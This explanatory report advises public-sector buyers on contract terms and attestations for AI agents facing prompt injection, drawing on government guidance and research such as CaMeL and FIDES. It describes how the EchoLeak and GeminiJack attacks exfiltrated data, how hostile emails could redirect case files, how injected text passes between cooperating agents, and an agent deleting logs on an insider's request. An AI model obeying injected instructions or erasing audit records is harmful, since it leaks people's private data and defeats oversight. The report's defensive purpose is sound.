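JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is the UK Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, issued in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for its own staff and makes named senior officers responsible for their organisations' compliance. One principle is that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A British pay office could fairly say that it can't demonstrate this for an agent without results from injection tests. JSP 936 directs the ministry and not its suppliers, so the office would still have to make those results a contract deliverable.

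NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are more general still. They call for AI that people can trace and test, and can switch off when it behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible headings for a contract with an agent vendor, but they contain no rule on individual tool calls.

Australia's government-wide policy on responsible AI use exempts the defence portfolio, so a defence buyer there cannot rely on it. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners deals with agents more directly than any other Australian text, but it is advice and does not bind vendors.

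### How far buying power goes

A defence buyer's harshest sanction is to exclude a supplier, and in 2026 the Pentagon used it against Anthropic, which develops Claude. The company had a contract worth $200 million, and its models were the first from a leading AI developer to run on the government's classified networks. Anthropic later said in a court petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

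Neither side gave way on those two. In early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts that the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results.

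Only one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is specific to defence. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under it, because the statute's definition of supply chain risk requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit. The heads of civilian agencies can also use the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that statute by two votes to one. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its operation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", and that she did not believe Congress intended that choice, according to MeriTalk's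 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, so the ruling could still change. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

For now, the department can remove a vendor that refuses its terms, but it did not get Anthropic to accept them. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's executives have said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars. The department could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers, and in May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A small buyer that depends on one vendor's agent is in a much weaker position.

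The sanction is also too drastic for routine negotiations. Under section 4713 the Secretary had to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. A pay office could hardly meet that test by showing that a vendor had declined to add an approval step. It would do better to ask for the step before signing, while it can still choose a competitor. Such a request should also meet less resistance than the Pentagon's did, since it limits what the agent does by mistake without changing the vendor's acceptable-use policy.

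A model trained to refuse requests that look like injection will sometimes refuse a legitimate order. If a court follows the majority's reasoning and looks only at the effect on the product, the vendor would be wise to disclose these refusals and get the buyer's agreement in writing. Disclosure also helps the pay office, which learns when the agent may decline to work.

### Running the agent on a closed network

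A defence buyer's most practical advantage is that it controls the network. Defense One (2026) reported that the January strategy includes a project to offer commercial models, among them Grok and Google's Gemini, at "IL-5" and above. Impact Level 5 is the department's cloud category for its more sensitive unclassified data, and secret information requires Level 6. A restricted network may still exchange data with the outside through controlled gateways, so the contract should specify which connections the agent will have.

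A defence buyer can demand that the whole product work without the internet. The vendor must then install the model and the harness on military servers, with no remote licence checks or other outside services. This affects protection against prompt injection, because some vendors may run their injection filters on their own servers. An agent cut off from the internet loses those filters, and test results for the commercial version no longer apply to the product the military is using. The buyer should require the vendor to list every protection that depends on an outside connection and to supply a local replacement for each.

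A defence buyer can also require assessors to hold security clearances and to test the agent on the classified network or a faithful copy of it. Cleared assessors can examine the agent's real permissions and tools, which an outside testing firm may not be allowed to see. But they are scarcer than uncleared assessors, and a civilian benefits office would pay more for them and gain little.

Isolation blocks the simplest theft, in which the agent emails a record to an outsider. It removes external communication from the "lethal trifecta" but leaves the private data and the untrusted content. Soldiers still send attachments, contractors still submit invoices, and staff still bring in files from other networks. A malware scan at the transfer point may pass a document whose only harmful content is a paragraph of English. Intelligence units have a harder problem because they collect an adversary's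 documents to read them. An adversary who expects this can plant instructions in those documents for the agent that will summarise them.

An injected agent can also do harm without reaching the internet. It could change the bank account on a soldier's file, delete a record, or copy secret material to a colleague who has no right to see it. It could hide that material in a routine report that someone later carries to a less protected network. An insider could plant the injected instructions as easily as an outsider.

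Closed networks also tend to receive updates late. If each new version needs a manual transfer and fresh approval, the army may still be running an old model months after the vendor releases one that resists more attacks. The vendor cannot monitor the logs remotely either, so it may not learn of an attack unless the army reports it. The contract should set a deadline for delivering security fixes to the closed network, and any attestation should specify the exact version installed there.

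## What does official security guidance ask of AI agents?

A buyer writing its own terms on tool calls and untrusted content can borrow much of the wording from security agencies and standards bodies, which have published a good deal of advice on AI agents. A contract can make any of this advice binding. But they wrote most of it for engineers, so the buyer has to separate the recommendations that would constrain a vendor from those that any vendor could claim to follow.

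### The five-nation guidance

The most detailed government text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the 30-page guidance contains more than 100 recommendations.

The agencies first advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data. The office's agent reads confidential case records, so on a plain reading the office should not run it. The guidance is not entirely consistent, because it also recommends approval steps for "high stakes actions", which an agent limited to low-risk work would rarely take.

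The agencies recommend deploying agents gradually, starting with little access and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it. The office could begin with an agent that sorts mail and drafts acknowledgements without access to case records. The contract could set an acceptance test for each further stage and let the office return to an earlier stage without penalty. The agencies also suggest considering simpler options for repetitive work. If most residents only want to know when a payment will arrive, a web page that shows the date may serve them better than an agent.

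The agencies' fictional support desk and procurement department both make the mistake of checking an agent's permissions only at the start. At the support desk, when an attacker takes over one component, the agent keeps relying on the stored approval, even for account functions that should need a new check each time. The agencies therefore recommend verifying identity and authorisation for every request at a central policy decision point, a service outside the agent that allows or refuses each one. They also recommend credentials that expire when the job ends.

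Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and systems should refuse any unregistered agent. The office's correspondence agent and the IT team's agent therefore need separate accounts, even though they are the same product. If they shared an account, anyone who stole the key from either agent would gain the access of both, and the logs would not show which agent had acted.

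The agencies use "isolation" to mean separating the agent from other systems, including its own logs. In another of their scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The remedy is to run agents where they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

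The guidance is much weaker on input isolation. The agencies recommend validating incoming content, filtering it for prompt injection and setting a clear order of priority among instructions. With these measures, the response to a hostile attachment still depends on the model. The agencies come closer to isolation when they recommend explicit control flows and separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader could summarise the attachment without being able to call any tools. However, the agencies do not specify what the reader may pass on, and a summary can carry the attacker's instructions to the agent that acts.

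The agencies are firmer about human approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need it. Their examples are system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the network. An email to a resident is network egress, so read literally, the guidance would require a clerk to approve every reply. The agencies also want a readable record of each tool the agent used and what it retrieved, but they warn that logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers miss what matters.

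Several recommendations need little rewriting, because each describes something that the harness or the agent's account either allows or does not.

| What the agencies recommend | Possible term in the office's contract |
|---|---|
| An approved list of tools and versions | The agent can call only the tools and versions listed in an annex, and the office approves any addition. |
| A check on each request | The harness checks every tool call against current permissions and never reuses an earlier approval. |
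| No write access to logs | The agent's account cannot change or delete any record of what the agent did. |
| No changes by an agent to its own privileges | Only a named administrator at the office can change the agent's permissions. |
| Credentials that expire | Each credential expires when the task ends, and after one hour at the latest. |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | The harness sends no email and deletes no record until a clerk approves. |

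The one-hour limit is an addition, since the agencies give no figure. Other recommendations would need tighter wording to be useful in a contract. For example, almost any filter could satisfy a requirement for "robust" input validation. The agencies also recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, which is called remote attestation. A buyer that asks for this should not accept a signed letter instead.

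Most of the terms in the table depend on the harness. *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces separate guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on how the harness affects an agent's security, governance and operational risk. A buyer could ask an integrator to respond to that guidance directly.

### NIST's work on agents is mostly unfinished

In early December 2026, NIST had no list of security controls specifically for AI agents, though US federal agencies already choose security controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue.

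NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments from 8 January to 9 March 2026 through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The consultation is closed and set no requirements, but its questions would still work well in a tender. Buyers could put two of them to bidders almost word for word. One asks what documentation from a model's developer would help the companies that build agents on the model. The other asks how far anyone can undo an agent's unwanted actions.

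The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and agent security and identity research. It promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no dates. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the standards work aims to produce voluntary guidelines. The initiative is an announced programme, so a vendor's claim to comply with it is meaningless. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that a related concept paper, on how organisations should identify and authorise agents, was released as a draft for comment.

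NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) would be the most useful project for buyers. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls that NIST adapts from a general baseline. An overlay for agents would give buyers numbered controls to cite and assessors a list to check. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper that proposed overlays for several uses, including single agents and multi-agent systems. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline for discussion, but only for predictive AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft text for either.

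NIST SP 800-53 already has controls on least privilege (AC-6) and on protecting audit records (AU-9). A contract can explicitly apply both to the agent's account.

The title of that last page reflects a change in terminology that could confuse anyone searching for these documents. Under an executive order of 29 September, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October NIST renamed the project COSIS. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A contract that refers to any of this work should give both the old and new names.

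NIST completed one text on agents in October, together with CISA and the National Security Agency. It contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents. Buyers should be careful about borrowing its terms, because its definition of a "control incident" excludes prompt injection. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits. The agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker directed it. If the office copied this definition into the vendor's reporting duty, the vendor would not have to report a hostile email that made the agent send out a case record. NIST also plans guidance on incidents in deployed systems and on what logs should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines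 AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The British code and the European standard

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, then developed it into the standard EN 304 223. The trade association techUK notes in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard also draws on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the final text. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

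The code and the standard have the same 13 principles. Buyers are better off citing the standard in a contract, because it has numbered provisions and a fixed version, and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

The standard requires developers and system operators to give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of that access. This is least privilege again, but the added risk assessment is useful because it is a document the office can ask to see.

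The provisions on input are less helpful. Developers and operators must check and clean data and inputs "when designing the model", which fits training data better than an email that arrives after deployment. A broader provision requires them to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If that includes prompt injection, which ETSI mentions only in the introduction, no vendor can truthfully commit to it without qualification.

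Under a more realistic provision, the developer must tell the system operator about threats it cannot resolve, and the operator must tell the users. A vendor that claims to follow the standard should therefore be able to provide a written account of the remaining injection risk. If it has none, the office should be concerned, because the vendor either has not followed the provision or believes it has solved prompt injection.

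The standard also requires technical measures to support human oversight wherever oversight serves to control a risk. A harness that holds each reply until a clerk approves it would meet this requirement, but an instruction telling clerks to check replies would hardly be enough. System operators must log what the system and its users do. The definition of a system operator covers both an organisation that deploys AI in its own systems and a business that does this for it under contract. The office and its vendor could therefore each assume that the other is keeping the logs, so the contract should specify who keeps them.

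ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, is for assessing whether a system conforms. A buyer that requests this assessment should ask for the findings on each of these provisions, because an overall claim of conformity would include the promise to withstand attacks.

### OWASP's list of risks

Outside government, the main reference is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include in their further reading. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", which covers prompt injection. Other entries include tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply chain weaknesses.

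The list gives buyers and vendors a common vocabulary. The office could ask each bidder to state, for all ten risks, which control it relies on and which company operates that control. Gaps in the answers would probably be more informative than the answers. But the list is a catalogue of risks with no pass mark, so nobody can check a claim to be "compliant with the OWASP Top 10".

### From a recommendation to a statement a vendor can sign

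The five nations' agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the privileges its task requires. The buyer still has to define the task and the minimum privileges it needs. Without those definitions, almost any vendor would sign a statement that its agent complies, because the statement could hardly be false. For example, a vendor could argue that its agent needs to be able to open every case file because nobody knows which resident will write next.

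For the claim to be checkable, the vendor has to state which agent and version it covers and which system that agent can reach. For the office, that might be version 4.2 of the correspondence agent and its access to the case system. The IT team's agent has different permissions, so it needs its own statement.

The claim also needs a limit that the agent could exceed, such as "one case record for each email" rather than "only the records it needs". Even with that limit, if the agent picks the record by the case number in the email, an attacker can get someone else's record by typing that person's number. The limit has to depend on something the sender does not control, such as a clerk linking the email to a case.

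As evidence, the vendor could attach the harness's settings and the results of a test. The testers should send requests for other records directly to the harness, not through the model. If they tested through the model and the model never requested a second record, they would not learn whether the harness would have refused.

Finally, the statement needs a date and a rule for renewing it, since the vendor may change the harness the following week. The finished version might read:

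> On 1 March 2027, version 4.2 of the correspondence agent could open one case record for each incoming email, the one a clerk had linked to it. In the attached test, the harness refused all 200 requests for other records. We will issue a new statement before we change this limit, and at least every six months.

This promise is much narrower than "our agent follows least privilege", but if it is false, the office can show that. It covers only what the vendor controls, so the office still has to restrict the agent's account in the case system to prevent a fault in the harness from exposing every record. The model also remains open to injection, and a hostile attachment could still lead the agent to misuse the one record it may open.

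The published guidance is far more useful to buyers on some matters than on others. In the table, advice is "specific" if a buyer could use it in a contract with little rewriting, and "general" if it would first need the kind of work shown above.

| Document | Untrusted input | Metadata | Authorisation of actions | Pipeline access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | General: filters, validation, separate roles | General, and only on tool descriptions | Specific: a check on each request, human approval | General: expiring credentials, secure development practices |
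| NIST request for information | Questions only | Nothing | Questions only | One question that mentions access to source code |
| NIST overlays for agents | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
| UK code and ETSI standard | General | Nothing on file names, headers or tool descriptions | General: necessary access, risk assessment, oversight | General: separate development environments |
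| OWASP list | Names the risk | Partly, under supply chain risks | Names the risk | Partly, under supply chain risks |

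## What can a vendor truthfully attest about isolating untrusted input?

The published guidance on untrusted input mostly recommends filters and validation, so a vendor can follow it and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a hostile attachment. Such a vendor can truthfully make only the statistical claim that its agent usually resists those instructions. A stronger, architectural claim is that untrusted content cannot determine which actions the agent takes or where data goes, even if it completely fools the model. Only the architectural claim describes input isolation, but vendors may use "isolation" for either. The office can find out which claim a vendor is making by asking what the agent would do if the model believed everything in the attachment.

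### Claims that the model usually resists

The NCSC's David C discussed training the model, marking the email as data and scanning it for attacks. These defences support only a statistical claim. So does sandwich prompting, which repeats the clerk's request after the email and is described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026).

Attack success rates can be low. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 frontier models against 272,000 attacks. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper also cites the TRAP benchmark, where the rates for six frontier models ranged from 13% to 43%. The difference suggests that the success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sent the office 200 hostile emails could expect one to work, and sending them would cost almost nothing.

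A vendor can truthfully attest to the rate it measured on a particular version, but that rate doesn't show what happens when an attack gets through.

### Two attacks that met no boundary

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider could exploit EchoLeak with a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot for something sensitive, the answer included a link to an image whose web address contained that information. Loading the image sent the information out without the employee clicking on anything.

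The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing external links, and its browser rules on which sites could supply content. Nothing in the design kept a stranger's email separate from the confidential material Copilot was using to answer.

In the GeminiJack case, described by Help Net Security, Google's enterprise search retrieved malicious instructions from shared documents or calendar entries and followed them, sending company data to an outside server. To address the problem, Google later separated its products Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise, which changed the structure of the system in a way that a better filter would not have.

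GeminiJack also shows that internal data can be unsafe, because the injected instructions came from the company's own storage. The office's case files contain years of letters from the public. If the harness treats everything from the case system as trusted, the agent could follow instructions in a hostile letter the next time it opens the file.

### Six patterns for limiting a fooled model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the large language model (LLM). Its principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to some degree.

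| Pattern | How it could work at the office | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "send the payment date", and never sees the result. | Make the model pick the wrong item |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads the email, and the harness allows no others. | Change the details of a planned call, such as the text of a reply |
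| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each attachment and returns only a permitted value, such as yes or no. | Get its own attachment misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools. Another, without tools, reads the email and stores its answers where the planner cannot see them. | Distort those answers, including a draft reply |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it on the email. | Distort the data that the program handles |
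| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the email once the model has turned it into a database query. | Influence the query |

All six patterns are designed to stop the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. A vendor that advertises an agent for any office task should therefore have trouble signing a claim about that agent's architecture.

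In a case study of an email and calendar assistant, they conclude that planning before reading would reduce the assistant's usefulness only slightly, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. But their assistant takes orders from the owner of the mailbox, whereas the office's agent starts work when a member of the public writes in, so the vendor has to decide whose words count as the request. If the harness gives the resident's email to the planning model as instructions, the separation achieves nothing, because the planner will follow any instructions in the email. The request has to come from the office, for example as a standing order to draft a reply using the case that a clerk has linked to the email.

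### How CaMeL tracks each value

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system that corrects a flaw in the pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the system's parts. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to send a resident the form she asks for in her email. The parts would handle this request as follows.

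1. The planning model sees the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps to read the email, find out which form the resident wants and where to send it, fetch the form and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step needs something from the email, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools.
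3. The interpreter stores the second model's answers as variables and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may receive it. The planning model never reads these values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

With the dual LLM pattern alone, a hostile email could not add a step to the plan, but it could still supply the attacker's address, and the planned "send" step would deliver the form there. CaMeL's tags mark the address as coming from the email, so the interpreter can stop the delivery. The vendor therefore has to attest both that untrusted content cannot change the plan and that a policy governs the values the plan uses.

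### FIDES and its label rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related Microsoft design called FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is no more trusted than its least trusted input, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

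ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔ means "take the more restrictive". Combining T with U gives U. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Once the model has read an untrusted email, FIDES also treats all the model's later output as untrusted, including its tool requests, because nobody can reliably tell which words in the context influenced it. Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against the tool's requirements. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and its arguments are both trusted. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is on the list of people permitted to read it. An integrator can relax the first policy for particular arguments, such as the text of a message.

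If the planning model read every email directly, the harness would soon have to block most of its actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. The planner can also have a second model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether the email requests a meeting. A yes or no answer carries only one bit, too little to hold a set of instructions, so a policy may let the planner act on it. The planner can also read the full text, but it can then no longer take actions that need a trusted decision.

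### An email that asks for a case file

Suppose an email arrives in the resident's name. It says she has moved and asks the agent to send her case file to a new email address, and the model treats all of this as true.

The harness checks the labels on the proposed call. The "send" tool requires a trusted recipient, but the new address is untrusted because it came from the email. The case file's list of readers includes only the office's caseworkers and the address already on record, which excludes the new address. The call fails both policies, so the harness blocks it or refers it to a clerk, however persuasive the email is.

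The resident may have moved, but the harness cannot verify this. A clerk can phone the number on file and, if the resident confirms the change, enter the new address. The harness then treats the address as trusted because the clerk entered it.

The protection depends on how the vendor sets up the labels and policies. If the harness labelled incoming email as trusted, or if the integrator let the "send" tool accept any recipient, the same software could release the file. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) likewise says the guarantee holds only when the data has appropriate labels and the policies are correct. The office should therefore ask to see the list of data sources with their labels, and the policy for each tool.

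### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, and later versions have more than 900 pairs of a task and an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores an attack by inspecting the simulated system afterwards, for instance to check whether an email was sent.

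The 2025 results for FIDES are dated because they come from GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks on, none did after Costa and colleagues removed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that the design works when the labels are right, but a vendor has to label fields correctly without seeing the attacks first.

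The checks made the agents less useful. On the office tasks, which are closest to the benefits office's work, the basic agent completed 75% without checks and 37% with them, while FIDES completed 59% with the same checks. On the banking tasks, the basic agent completed 98.8% without checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Averaged over all four settings with checks on, FIDES did 8 percentage points better than the basic agent, and 16 points better when both used o1.

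Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer results for CaMeL in October 2026. They divided the AgentDojo tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and configuration. The table gives the attack success rates. Multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL, also protects the messages that agents send each other.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
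| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored zero without any of these protections. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the defence have beaten every frontier model in other tests. Buyers can no longer tell from a perfect AgentDojo score whether an agent has an isolating design. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policy on data, so their results don't show how well it would stop a file from going to the wrong address.

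The loss of usefulness appears to shrink as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL inside each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than one further point.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, improved on FIDES in February 2026 with a design called PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans the harness would block. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that needed approval for every action with consequences. The drawbacks of isolation look smaller in this comparison, because the realistic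 alternative for an office is often an agent that keeps stopping to ask for approval.

PRUDENTIA also lets a person endorse an email, after which the harness treats its contents as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But a clerk who endorses a hostile email gives it the authority that isolation had withheld. The vendor should disclose any such function and let the office switch it off.

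### When one agent passes work to another

A vendor might build the office's product from three agents, one that reads mail, one that searches records and one that sends replies. Each could run CaMeL correctly while the product as a whole remained open to attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

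The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its written instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it planned a second message to the attacker's address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark. They also prove that it can happen in any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, if the agents can freely use each other's results in new requests.

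Multi-CaMeL keeps tool output out of instructions by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something a tool returned. A vendor's statement about isolation should therefore cover the whole product and every handover inside it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes the broader mathematical objection that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. Costa and colleagues concede a related limit of FIDES, which controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. For example, if the agent sends a certain form only to people under investigation, anyone who receives it learns of the investigation, even though no confidential text has left the office.

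### Products that use these designs

Buyers can now ask for such designs in commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* had earlier objected that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. The release doesn't disprove that objection, because FIDES is a different system, but vendors can no longer say that such designs exist only in research papers.

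The toolkit lets an integrator isolate input, but the integrator still has to label the office's data and set the policies. Microsoft's announcement describes the confidentiality labels as public or private. Two residents' files would both be labelled private, so the office should ask whether the vendor's labels can also prevent one resident's record from being sent to the other.

Smaller companies offer related designs. Sequrity AI's documentation, *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents*, recommends the CaMeL approach over a single model that does everything. In *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, Querna describes how the company C1 divides approving access requests among agents with different clearance levels, so that a compromised agent cannot reach the important controls. Both are the companies' own accounts, so a buyer would need to see the configuration and test it.

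### What isolation leaves open

The second model still has to read the hostile letter, and instructions in the letter can corrupt its output. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary. At the office, a paragraph buried in a long appeal might make the model write that a doctor had confirmed a disability when the medical report contradicted this. The labels would correctly mark the summary as coming from an untrusted letter, but a clerk who relied on it could still make the wrong decision.

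Draft replies are also risky because the second model may need both the letter and the case record to write one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a manipulated draft can conceal sensitive data or carry a new injection to its next reader. The office can reduce the damage by having the harness pass the second model only the case-record fields that the reply needs, such as the payment date.

An attacker can also put false information in a permitted field, such as a correctly formatted bank account number that belongs to a thief. In the map-reduce pattern, a malicious file can cause the agent to classify it as an invoice, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a fake invoice could do the same. In such cases, isolation reduces prompt injection to ordinary fraud. The office already has checks for fraud and should keep them when it buys the agent.

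Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found that these made up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but 44% of its banking tasks, many of which involve reading a file and following its instructions. No design can let an agent follow a document's instructions and also prevent the document from determining the agent's actions. The IT team's agent has this problem when it fixes code based on a bug report, so the vendor may be unable to sign the same statement for it.

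For letters, a fixed list of categories often solves the problem. The second model can classify an email as a payment question, a change of address, a complaint or something else, and the office decides beforehand what the agent does in each case. An attacker can then choose the category but cannot invent a new action. Every action must therefore be safe even when an attacker chooses it, which rules out actions such as "close the case".

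CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantees do not cover instructions hidden in a tool's description.

### Wording for an attestation

The vendor could not truthfully sign this statement:

> Our agent isolates all untrusted input and is therefore immune to prompt injection.

An email can still distort a summary or draft written by a well-built agent, so a vendor cannot truthfully claim that its agent is immune to prompt injection. A buyer would learn nothing about the product's labels and policies from a statement that it "uses CaMeL" or "is built on FIDES", even if the statement is true.

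An architectural claim has the advantage that testers can check it without finding an attack that works. They can replace the second model's answers with whatever an attacker would want, such as a new address or a different category, and see whether the harness still keeps to its limits. If those tests succeed and the settings match, the vendor could sign a statement like this one:

> On 1 March 2027, the planning model in version 4.2 of the correspondence agent received nothing from emails, attachments or case records except, for each email, one category from the list in Annex B. Its only other inputs were the office's instructions and the tool descriptions in Annex A. The harness sent email only to the address on record for the case a clerk had linked, or to an address a clerk had entered. Code outside the model enforced these limits in every agent and handover listed in Annex C. A hostile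 email could still cause the agent to choose the wrong category or to write a false or misleading summary or draft. We will issue a new statement before we change any of these limits.

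## What should buyers ask about metadata?

A vendor can isolate the text of emails and attachments but overlook their metadata. An email has a subject line, a sender's display name and technical headers, and an attachment has a file name and properties such as title and author. If the harness copies any of this content metadata into the context, the model reads it like any other text.

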